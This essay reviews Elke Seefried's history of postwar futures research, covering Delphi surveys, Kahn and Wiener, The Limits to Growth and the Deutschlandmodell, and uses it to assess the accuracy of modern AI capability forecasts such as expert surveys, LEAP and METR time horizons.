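# Elke Seefried's history of futures research as background for AI forecasting

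## How futures research rose and lost confidence, 1945–1980

Elke Seefried is a German historian who studies how people in the twentieth century tried to know and plan the future. She holds a chair in modern history and cultures of knowledge at RWTH Aachen University. Her main work is a history of futures research, a field that took shape in the 1950s and 1960s and tried to use scientific methods to study, forecast and influence the long-term future. Futures researchers polled experts, wrote scenarios, built computer models and offered the results to governments. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now do much the same, and enough time has passed for historians to see what became of the earlier attempt.

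Seefried's *Zukünfte* ("Futures") came out in German in 2015 and won prizes from the German historians' association and the Bavarian Academy of Sciences. Its subtitle refers to the field's "rise and crisis" between 1945 and 1980. *Shaping Tomorrow's World* (2024) is her revised and expanded English edition, and its subtitle no longer includes the word "crisis".

### Seefried's claim and her evidence

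Seefried read the field's journals in English, German and French. She also used the private papers of several leading futurists, the files of West German ministries, and the archives of the Ford Foundation, the OECD and UNESCO. She interviewed some of the people involved as well. The unpublished papers let her compare what futurists told the public with what they thought in private.

Seefried's central claim in *Shaping Tomorrow's World* is that social and cultural factors shape knowledge about the future. These include the education and beliefs of the people who produce it, and the politics of their time and place. The idea comes from Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist who argued in 1935 that scientists see their subject through a "thought style", a set of shared assumptions that directs what they notice and how they interpret it. Seefried uses Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions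 to ask whether the futurists created a new paradigm, meaning a shared model for doing research. She also takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea that people in a scientific field compete for money and authority as well as for truth.

Few historians would dispute a modest version of this claim. A forecaster's background can explain why he asks a particular question and trusts a particular method, but it doesn't establish whether his answer is right, and that limits any argument based on the claim.

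### From war planning to a science of the future

Operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military operations, developed during the Second World War in Britain's navy and the American government's wartime science office. After 1945 the US government kept funding such work, much of it at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began by advising the Air Force.

RAND's researchers drew on game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an opponent who is also choosing, and on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The basic idea of cybernetics is feedback, as when a thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Enthusiasts thought that organisms, machines and societies all worked through feedback, so that anyone who understood the loops could steer them. At RAND these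 ideas contributed to systems analysis, which treats a problem as a set of interacting parts and compares decisions by tracing their effects through the whole. RAND's staff also developed the techniques that futurists would use for decades: computer simulation, the scenario, and the Delphi survey, which questions anonymous experts in several rounds.

The new field's methods were mostly American, but its philosophy was largely European, and Seefried insists that ideas crossed the Atlantic in both directions. One meeting place was the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist network of intellectuals backed by the CIA and closely tied to the Ford Foundation. Futuribles, which the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel started in 1960–61 with Ford money, grew out of that circle. Ford hoped for knowledge that would help stabilise Western democracy, but de Jouvenel cared most about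 how one could think about the future at all. The foundation declined to renew the grant in 1966, and the French government then covered part of the cost.

By that time much of Western Europe was having a planning boom. Economic growth had increased government revenue, and Keynesian economics had persuaded politicians that they could manage an economy by using spending and taxation to smooth out booms and slumps. West Germans had distrusted planning in the 1950s, largely because East Germany practised it, but in the mid-1960s politicians of several parties changed their minds. The socialist states meanwhile developed their own version of futures research, called "prognostics". Around 1970, publishers released 80 to 120 books a year on the future in English alone.

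Seefried finds that nearly all futurists shared certain convictions, though they disagreed about a great deal else. They believed that scientific and technical change was speeding up, so past experience was becoming a less useful guide. They thought science had also supplied the means to cope, above all the computer and cybernetics. They also believed that many futures were possible and that people could choose among them. This last belief mattered politically in the Cold War because it set the West apart from Marxists, who claimed to know where history was going.

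The idea that people can choose their future is hard to reconcile with forecasting, because it leaves unclear what a forecaster predicts. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, offered an answer in a 1967 passage that Seefried places at the head of her book. He wrote that possible futures come with "associated probabilities that can be estimated and, to some extent, manipulated". On this view, estimating the future and steering it were parts of the same job. Seefried calls the excess this led to *Steuerungseuphorie* ("euphoria of steering"), the belief that experts could calculate society's future and then control it.

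### Three thought styles

Some people were more euphoric than others, and Seefried's idea of thought styles is useful for understanding these differences. The longest chapter of her book is about the people behind these styles.

De Jouvenel and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker represent the normative style. They began by asking what a good future would be and how to keep order and peace in an age of rapid technical change. De Jouvenel held that nobody can know the future in the strict sense, and he called looking ahead an art that depends on the practitioner's judgement. These men thought hardest about whether forecasting was possible, and they were also the most comfortable with having an educated elite do it.

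The empirical-positivist style, which dominated the 1960s, was centred in American think tanks. Seefried counts Helmer among its members, along with Herman Kahn, who made his name at RAND with scenarios of nuclear war, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the West German engineer Karl Steinbuch. They wanted to measure the future by extrapolating trends, questioning experts and running simulations, and they hoped for results as objective as those of other sciences. Kahn claimed in a co-written work that a realistic war game might predict at least some aspects of the future "quite accurately". Helmer knew that a prediction is not a fact, but Seefried reports that he defended forecasts based on experts' tacit knowledge, a background understanding that they cannot fully put into words, as more reliable than any comparable alternative.

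Robert Jungk, a writer, and Ossip Flechtheim, a political scientist, represent the critical-emancipatory style. Both came from the political left, and the Nazis had driven them into exile. They suspected that knowledge of the future helped those already in power to rule, and they wanted ordinary people to take part in designing the world they would live in. Around 1970 this style hardened into a "critical futurology" with neo-Marxist leanings. West German futurists then fell out so badly, over company money among other things, that it weakened their institutions for years.

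The biographies are good evidence for Seefried's central claim. Helmer, who left Germany in 1934, combined the logical empiricism he had learned there with the methods he found at RAND. Flechtheim conceived "futurology" as an émigré in the United States, after living under dictatorship. But the styles of futures research are best taken as tendencies that a person could move between, since Bell, Helmer and even Kahn softened their positivism after years of contact with de Jouvenel's circle.

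### How the confidence went

Seefried's dates suggest that the oil crisis of autumn 1973 and the recession after it only partly explain the loss of confidence. The crisis and recession made the previous decade's growth forecasts look foolish, but the field had begun to change a few years earlier. *Futures*, a summary of her project by the Institut für Zeitgeschichte, where she completed it, places the break in "the years around 1970". Seefried's later survey article, *Geschichte der Zukunft* (2023), dates the start of the field's rather abrupt environmental turn to 1970–71.

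At a large conference in Kyoto in 1970, Japanese futurologists presented fantastic high-tech designs for the future, and other participants responded that the field should start from human needs and democracy. Environmental concern entered the field at almost the same time, and Seefried argues that the field's own method contributed to this. Researchers using cybernetics were supposed to study the whole system, which ultimately meant the whole planet, and the planet proved far too complex to understand, let alone plan. *The Limits to Growth* warned in 1972 of a coming collapse, but it still relied on a computer model to forecast it. In the early 1970s, many futurists lost their optimism about the future before they lost their confidence in forecasting.

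Futures researchers' trouble with governments also began before the oil crisis. By 1971 it was becoming clear in Bonn that the budget would not cover all the reforms planners had drawn up. Ministries guarded their independence, and the Berlin Centre for Futures Research, the most ambitious of the West German institutes, was disappointing the officials who had hired it.

Doubts about method became prominent somewhat later, in the mid-1970s. After Prognos, a commercial forecasting firm, failed to predict the recession, it promised less and stated its basic assumptions at the outset. Seefried accepts that the economic shock mattered for empirical forecasters of this kind, but she gives more weight to the field's own crisis scenarios, which led researchers to question the ideas of progress and control on which their work rested. Her ranking is plausible, but her evidence cannot quite prove it.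 The oil crisis came only about a year and a half after *The Limits to Growth* and seemed to many people to confirm the book, so nobody can say how far the self-doubt would have gone if the boom had continued.

Seefried calls what followed the pragmatic turn. Futurists claimed less for their forecasts and admitted that objective knowledge of the future was out of reach. They combined computer models with written scenarios and expert surveys, and they involved the people whom plans would affect, for example through the future workshops that Jungk devised. Seefried describes this as a learning process, and it changed the empirical-positivist style most. But time horizons shrank, and some researchers focused so much on present needs and values that they more or less stopped forecasting.

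In the late 1970s, some Western futurists began to treat technical innovation chiefly as a source of growth and competitiveness. The 1960s forecast of a "post-industrial society" had included more leisure and education, but governments now used it to argue that workers must adapt.

### Was it a crisis?

In West Germany, von Weizsäcker's Max Planck Institute in Starnberg closed in 1981, and the country's main society and main institute for futures research both ended within a year or so. In Britain, the Thatcher government dissolved a modelling unit in the environment department, also in 1981. The claim that experts could calculate and steer a society's development lost credibility too, and according to Seefried, when the field later revived, it no longer made that claim.

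"Crisis" is a misleading word for the field as a whole, because futures research spread well beyond the West during the same decade and its range of methods widened. Scholars from poorer countries joined its networks and used them to argue for a fairer world economy. In her 2023 survey, Seefried reports the argument that the history of planning in the 1970s and 1980s cannot be written only as a story of crisis and loss. She also traces today's "foresight", a form of long-range strategy work that relies on dialogue with the people concerned, to what futurists learned in that period. The talk of crisis was also partly a way to prompt action. Some futurists published warning forecasts so that people would act to prevent what they described, which implies that these futurists still thought the future could be influenced.

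Futures research recovered from the 1990s onwards. Economic shocks had contributed to its decline in the 1970s, but the dot-com crash and the financial crisis brought it clients, because companies and governments wanted guidance. A likely reason for the difference is that the field no longer promised control. That promise had collapsed in the 1970s, though most of the methods survived.

### A rival reading, and what the evidence leaves out

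Jenny Andersson, a Swedish scholar at Sciences Po in Paris, covers much of the same history more critically in *The Future of the World* (2018). She sees the future as something people fought over in order to control the Cold War world or radically change it. She mainly distinguishes people who used the future to preserve the existing order from those who treated the future as something to imagine afresh.

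In an essay on the book for economic sociology_the european electronic newsletter (2019), Andersson describes prediction as a social technology, a means of getting others to act. Philosophers had long seen the self-fulfilling prophecy as a logical problem for forecasters, but she argues that futurists learned to treat it as an advantage, because an image of the future can guide behaviour and so bring that future about. In her account, the RAND forecasters who looked for the best future put their own preferences first, and their successors sell the same service to companies and international bodies.

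Seefried notes that some of Andersson's theses echo her own, and the two accounts are largely compatible. Seefried focuses on what futurists believed and how they came to doubt it, while Andersson focuses on what forecasting did for the people who practised it. Seefried also rejects the view, which she finds in Andersson among others, that futures research was a social-science project. She objects that cybernetics and systems analysis rested on the natural sciences. Andersson explains motives and money better, but her reading is hard to test against any single forecast because a prediction that serves its author's interests may still come true.

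*Governing the future* (Andersson and Keizer, 2014) further complicates Seefried's chronology. It compares two state bodies for long-term thinking, which the Dutch and Swedish governments created in 1972, when confidence in futures research was already failing in West Germany. Neither country simply imported American methods. Each first had a fierce public argument about whether experts had any right to speak for the future and how to keep them under democratic control. One country then treated prediction as a technocratic task of foretelling the future, and the other as an open process for producing alternative national scenarios. The West German disappointment was therefore one outcome among several, rather than part of a general retreat by governments from the long term in the early 1970s.

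Reviewers have received Seefried's book warmly. Berghahn, which publishes the book in English, quotes *Historische Zeitschrift*, a leading German history journal, calling it a milestone in a young field, and the journal *pro Zukunft* predicting that it will become a standard reference. Publishers choose the praise they print, so these quotations are better evidence of the book's standing than of any weaknesses it may have.

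Seefried acknowledges some of the limits of her history. Her close study of how futurists advised politicians covers only West Germany. She follows scholars from the Global South through the international networks they joined, but she uses no primary sources from their countries. Her narrative also ends in the 1980s, so any lessons for AI are the reader's own inference. Andersson's essay does mention AI. She writes that future research migrated into risk studies, artificial intelligence and neuroscience in the 1980s and 1990s, but she gives no example, so the remark is a lead for other historians to follow up.

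Seefried does not measure how accurate the forecasts were, which is the most important limit of her work for judging forecasters. The papers and journals she uses record what futurists believed, claimed and regretted, and a field may lose faith in methods that were working tolerably well. In 2023 she gave a reason for not scoring forecasts: politicians and campaigners reacted to the warning in *The Limits to Growth*, for example, and their actions changed the future it described. This objection is fair when people try to prevent what a forecast describes, but it is much weaker for a forecast of the year a technology will arrive, which anyone can later check.

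## Asking experts when something will happen

RAND's researchers made many checkable forecasts, each giving the year a technology would arrive, and many of those years have now passed. They got the dates by surveying experts with the Delphi method. Khodyakov (2023) dates the method to the early 1950s and notes that people often use it as a substitute for empirical evidence where none exists. AI forecasters usually lack such evidence because the systems they are asked about have not been built yet.

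### How a Delphi survey works

In a committee of experts, one member argues better than the rest, people dislike abandoning a view they have defended in public, and undecided members follow the majority. A Delphi survey keeps the experts apart to limit these problems. They fill in questionnaires, the organisers send back a statistical summary, and everyone may then revise their answers without knowing who said what.

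Gordon and Helmer (1964) described each step in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They began with an open question, asking a panel on scientific breakthroughs which inventions the world urgently needed and which of those it could have within fifty years. The replies yielded 49 items. In the second round, panel members divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods for each item, according to when they thought it would arrive. Gordon and Helmer then calculated the year by which each person gave the item an even chance of arriving. They took the median, or middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.

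They judged that the panel roughly agreed on ten items, and invited anyone who strongly differed to object. They picked 17 of the other items for more work, reworded some of them, and asked people whose dates fell outside a stated range to explain why. They passed those reasons on to the panel in the fourth questionnaire. For example, most of the panel thought that chemical control of some hereditary defects would be feasible by 2000. The panel now read a minority's argument that it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to treat the embryo, which they could not reach until they learned to grow one outside the womb. The median stayed at 2000, and the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1989–2015 to 1990–2010.

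Such narrowing is normal. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported a "pronounced convergence" over successive rounds in most cases. Estimates can converge without becoming more accurate, as an invented example shows.

Suppose five experts say that a machine will arrive in 1975, 1980, 1985, 2000 and 2030. The median is 1985, and the middle half runs from 1980 to 2000. After seeing these figures, they revise their answers, in the same order, to 1980, 1983, 1985, 1990 and 2000. The median is still 1985, but the middle half narrows to 1983–1990. The panel now looks much surer, but there is no evidence that its answer is more accurate. If the machine arrives in 1998, that date is within the first range but not the second, and the expert who changed 2000 to 1990 has moved away from a nearly correct answer.

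Convergence would be a good sign if the people who changed their estimates were the ones who knew less and had heard a better argument, but a bad sign if they changed them because they felt out of line. The medians and quartiles don't show which of these happened.

### The forecasts of 1964

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people replied each time. More than half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Only six were European, including Bertrand de Jouvenel, who took part despite his doubts about forecasting.

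The table gives six of the final forecasts. Each date is the one by which the typical panel member thought the event had an even chance of happening.

| Forecast | Median (middle half) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 |
| Simple, cheap and effective birth control | 1970 (1970–1983) | The pill was in wide use in rich countries by then |
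| Wide acceptance of drugs that change personality | 1983 (1980–2000) | Depends on whether antidepressants count |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No commercial fusion power station yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not possible before the 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral disease | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved |

The item on IQ tests comes closest in the study to a modern AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Gordon and Helmer first asked about machine intelligence in vaguer terms. They then specified a machine that could take a standard test, which needed only to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In the third round, the median answer was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, the median moved to 1990 and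 the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000. Programs that could take such a test from the printed page arrived only in the 2020s, so the panel had become more confident while moving further from the actual date, as in the invented example.

The median forecast for personality drugs moved even more, from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, during the one-year study. In that time, Gordon and Helmer reworded the question and the panel's membership changed, so they couldn't say what caused the shift.

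Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, judges the study more favorably. She counts artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation among the many predictions that came true. But the study predicted that automatic translating machines would be helping worldwide communication by 1984, decades before they worked well. A forecast of a date has to get the date right, and Bauman's more generous test would also count the IQ machine as a success. She does record a clear miss on population. The study predicted a world population of about 8 billion in 2100, and it had nearly reached that by 2020.

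The spread of the panels' answers was in some ways more informative than the median. Gordon and Helmer found that the middle half of the answers spanned, on average, about as many years as the event was away. For an event expected in 36 years, the middle half typically ran from 24 to 60 years ahead, even after repeated questioning had cut the spread on a typical item to about five-eighths of its original width. The answers indicated that the experts had only a rough idea of when anything several decades off would happen, and people who quoted only the median left out that uncertainty.

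### Helmer's defence and Sackman's attack

In 1964 Helmer had no record of successes to support his faith in experts' tacit knowledge. He and Gordon argued instead that governments already plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, and so already depend on somebody's guess about the future. They thought governments would do better to collect the guesses of recognised experts systematically, and that even a slight gain in reliability would be worth having. Helmer and Gordon added that the objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to looser ways of using judgement.

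This is a good argument for asking experts carefully, but it doesn't show how far to trust their answers. Gordon and Helmer also never tested Delphi against the looser methods, and admitted they didn't know whether it produced a better consensus than a round-table discussion.

They also acknowledged that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous and that panel members had answered questions outside their competence. They partly accepted the complaint that reporting medians works against the lone dissenter, who may turn out to be right.

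One panel member objected that announcing a forecast can change the outcome, which is close to Seefried's reason for not scoring *The Limits to Growth*. Gordon and Helmer answered with mathematics. Let *f(x)* be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is *x*. To stay truthful, a forecaster must announce an *x* for which *f(x)* = *x*. Since *x* and *f(x)* both lie between 0 and 1, such an *x* exists as long as small changes in the announcement have only small effects on the event's probability.

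In an invented example, a crisis has a 30% chance if the forecaster announces no risk, and each point of announced risk leads people to take precautions that remove half a point of real risk. If the announced risk is *x*, the real risk is *f(x)* = 0.3 − 0.5*x*, and the two are equal at 20%. Honest forecasts are therefore possible in principle even when they affect the event, but the forecaster has to know how people will respond, which may be harder to predict than the event.

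Ten years later RAND published a much harsher review of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method fell short of professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. The organisers had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert. They asked vague questions and accepted snap answers to complex ones. He called the agreement they produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". His most serious complaint was that the organisers did not check the answers against independent evidence. Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown by experiment that it worked.

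Sackman also reported considerable evidence that laymen's answers were often indistinguishable from experts'. This is the most damaging criticism of Helmer's case, because if laymen do as well as experts, the experts' tacit knowledge adds nothing.

The attack also has gaps. Sackman acknowledged that he hadn't read all the studies, and he said the unreliability of most of them was suggested but not proven. He also didn't systematically compare Delphi with rival techniques such as extrapolation or scenarios. Helmer had claimed only that Delphi was better than the alternatives, so the two men were partly addressing different questions. Sackman proposed a properly designed questionnaire, run by social scientists trained in measurement. That would record experts' views about the year 2000 more accurately, but it wouldn't make those views any more likely to be right. His demand that someone check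 the answers is much harder to dismiss.

Some defenders of forecasting fell back on a more modest claim. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, accepts that forecasts are often inaccurate and proposes judging them by whether they help planners distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Delphi is still used, and Khodyakov regards it as best practice for quantifying a group's judgement.

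### Surveys of AI experts

Most surveys of AI researchers don't let respondents revise their answers, the part of Delphi that RAND cared about most. In one that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, 2,778 researchers answered without seeing one another's replies. The survey asked nearly the same question in two ways. The researchers collectively gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave even odds by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. A second round might have led some respondents to notice the inconsistency.

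The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, did let people revise in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, read one another's arguments, and could change their answers. The two groups hardly moved closer together on the chance that AI would cause human extinction, so feedback doesn't always bring the convergence that RAND saw. When the institute later scored the short-range questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. Each had given AI less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July of that year.

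The institute's current panel, LEAP, questions the same people repeatedly so they can update their views as events unfold. The writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd thinks anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

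Some of the forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. He also expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year before that. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, four times out of five. Models did this in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had already reached $100 billion in July.

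The worst forecast was about original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

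The date RAND's panel gave for its IQ machine was at least thirty years too early, and the date these researchers gave was nearly thirty years too late. Experts' dates for AI have been badly wrong in both directions, so a reader can't correct them by always adding or always subtracting years.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% counts as the same step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees the score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will guess much too low.

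His scorecard has limits. He was marking his own work along with everyone else's, and the few questions mostly depend on how fast the models improve, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones. The timing also biases the comparison. By October, a forecast of a rising score for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but it couldn't yet have proved too high. That might explain a narrow miss, but not one as large as 32% against 94%. Most of the forecasters were also right about something important, that there would be no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

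Some AI forecasts did predict faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which described an unusually rapid advance, and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts because the more cautious ones were further off.

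### What to check in an expert survey

Experts' fields affect which questions they can answer well. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026), in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, asked foreign policy specialists about AI in 2035. They can speak with authority about how governments behave, but they are well-informed outsiders on how capable the models will be. Insiders' forecasts have a different weakness, since they can rest on plans that may not hold. RAND's space panel agreed closely about the next 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. The panel's forecast for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon. Today's AI developers also know their own plans better than anyone, but those plans, too, depend on continued funding.

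A survey question should describe an event that a stranger could later confirm, such as a system reaching a given score on a named test. "Widespread use" is too vague because people could disagree about whether it had happened. If a survey asked about the same event in two ways, any account of the survey should report both answers.

A forecast that gives a single date should also give the spread of the experts' answers, preferably from before they saw one another's. It also helps to know what probability the date represents. When Gordon and Helmer asked for the year by which an event was 90% likely, the typical answer was almost twice as far away as the year for 50%. An expert who says "ten years" may mean a 50% chance by then, and may not put the chance at 90% until year eighteen.

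Finally, it helps to know how the same people's earlier answers scored. RAND's panels had no such scores, and most of their dates took decades to test. LEAP asks about the end of the current year or the next, so its errors show up quickly and its members can learn from them, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025. Accuracy over one year is only weak evidence of accuracy over twenty, but Sackman could not find even weak evidence of accuracy in the Delphi studies he read.

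## Building models and writing scenarios

An expert can give a date in a survey without explaining how the event will come about. Futurists who wanted an explanation extrapolated trends, built simulation models and wrote scenarios, often for the same project. To extrapolate, a forecaster extends a past trend and need not know what drives it. A simulation model needs much more theory, because its builders must write equations for how each quantity affects the others so that a computer can work out how they change together. A scenario describes one possible path into the future and can include events that nobody knows how to put into an equation, such as a coup. Seefried distinguishes scenarios from forecasts, which are exact statements about what to expect.

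Herman Kahn worked on both simulations and scenarios at RAND. Seefried reports in *Zukünfte* (2015) that Kahn and a colleague thought war planners should study some improbable situations because they would matter so much if they occurred. Kahn also praised the "complete control" that researchers had in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. He wrote that an experimenter who wanted a "green-eyed pig with curly hair and six toes" could have one immediately, provided its probability wasn't zero. But the experimenter controls only the model, and someone still has to check how closely it resembles the world.

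### Kahn and Wiener's year 2000

In the mid-1960s Kahn turned from nuclear war to the future in general, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. They extended trends in population, output and technology into what they called a "surprise-free" projection, then added variations, mainly about world politics. They used no elaborate simulations and deliberately left out unlikely upheavals. In their projection the United States had the world's largest economy in 2000 and the Soviet Union the second largest, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Knowing about the breakup would probably have been more useful to a planner in 1967 than knowing most of the trends.

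The book also listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate. The best rated included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

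It is hard to say whether 45% is a poor result, since nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same list. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to fault. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers a milder reading but finds evidence against it elsewhere in the book. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one in favour, a probability of about 83%. If the 100 innovations were more likely than those 25, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them more than 83%, nearly twice the share that came true.

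About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright asks whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they found no explanation in their data.

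This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters. But Kahn and Wiener only had to say what would exist within 33 years, while someone forecasting an AI timeline has to get the date roughly right. RAND's date for a machine that could pass an IQ test was off by decades. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. That is a reason to take trend lines seriously, as long as the trend continues.

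### The Limits to Growth

The Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials, wanted to study the world's problems as one system. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a rough world model for this purpose and published it in 1971. A team under his former student Dennis Meadows refined it and published *The Limits to Growth* the next year.

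Their model linked population, industrial output, food, raw materials and pollution. As industry grows, it uses up raw materials and pollutes more. Scarcer materials cost more to obtain and so take up a growing share of investment, until industry can no longer grow. In the "standard run", which assumed no major physical, social or political change, population and industry grew exponentially, reached their limits before 2100 and then fell quickly. The team also tried modest changes, such as substitutes for scarce materials, but these runs still ended in collapse, this time because of pollution. They saw no way to avoid collapse except to deliberately end the growth of both population and capital.

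An invented example shows why exponential growth worried them. Suppose a mineral reserve would last *R* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *g* each year. The reserve then lasts *T* = ln(1 + *gR*)/*g* years. If *R* is 100 and *g* is 4%, it lasts only 40 years. Finding a second reserve of the same size adds just 15 years.

The same formula also supports the critics' case. If better technology cuts the growth in use from 4% to 2%, the original reserve lasts 55 years without any new discoveries. If technology cancels the growth, the reserve lasts 100 years, and if use falls by 1% a year, it never runs out. The reserve's projected life therefore ranges from 40 years to unlimited, depending on a rate of technical progress that nobody could know in 1972.

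Economists made this objection at once. They also complained that the data were thin and that the team had ignored prices, which rise when a material becomes scarce and lead people to find substitutes. Seefried (2017), in *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945*, counts Kahn among the critics. The most thorough criticism came from a group at the University of Sussex. One of its members, the physicist Hugh Cole, rebuilt the model and showed that slight changes to the data produced completely different futures.

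Meadows and the Club of Rome replied that the runs were scenarios, not forecasts. The book said it offered no exact predictions, but also that a computer could trace the consequences of the team's assumptions "without error". Both statements can be true, because a computer can calculate perfectly from bad assumptions. But the reply doesn't address Cole's criticism, because if small changes in the data can remove the collapse, the standard run gives little reason to think a collapse is likely.

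The book nevertheless sold about 12 million copies. Seefried argues that criticism of economic growth was already spreading for environmental reasons, and that the computer model gave it scientific authority. Other futurists' reactions support her. Robert Jungk complained that its authors treated the computer as an almost infallible oracle, yet he also called their simulation a breakthrough. But the book's supporters also sent unrequested copies to about 5,000 influential people, and the oil crisis began the following year, so nobody can say how many readers the computer model persuaded.

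### A model with several futures

The *Deutschlandmodell* ("Germany model") is an example of futures research after the pragmatic turn. In 1975 West Germany's research ministry asked the engineer Eduard Pestel to turn a world model he had co-written into a model of the country. Pestel's group combined the model's equations with several scenarios. One assumed normal development, and others assumed large transfers of capital to poorer countries, restrictions on foreign trade, or a growing energy shortage. The physicist Wolf Häfele, who had led the development of West Germany's fast breeder reactor, was among those who pressed for the energy scenario, so the choice of scenarios was not entirely neutral.

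The results, published in 1977–78, attracted attention mainly for what they implied about jobs. The group expected a better-educated population to want more work, but expected consumers to buy too little to provide it, because there would be fewer of them and they would already own much of what they wanted. In the reference scenario, unemployment rose from about one million to nearly four million at the beginning of the 1980s, then fell below one million during the 1980s and 1990s.

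Official unemployment averaged about 0.9 million in 1980, 1.8 million in 1982 and 2.3 million in 1983. The group correctly foresaw a steep rise but greatly overestimated its size. It was also wrong about the recovery, since unemployment was still about 1.9 million in 1990. Pestel's group had recommended shorter working hours and early retirement, but these measures came too late to explain the early error by preventing unemployment. West Germany's early-retirement law dates from 1984 and the metalworkers' shorter week from 1985, after the projected peak.

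Most newspapers gave little attention to the range of scenarios and reported that 2.5 million people would be out of work in 1990. Some readers concluded that education was no longer worthwhile. Publishing several scenarios evidently doesn't stop people from treating one as the forecast. The ministry was more careful. It found the model thought-provoking but wouldn't base recommendations on it, because the equations left out some of the ways the economy worked.

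### Extending a trend in AI

Many AI forecasters start, as Kahn and Wiener did, by extending a trend. The one they use most comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself may finish much sooner. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

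In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

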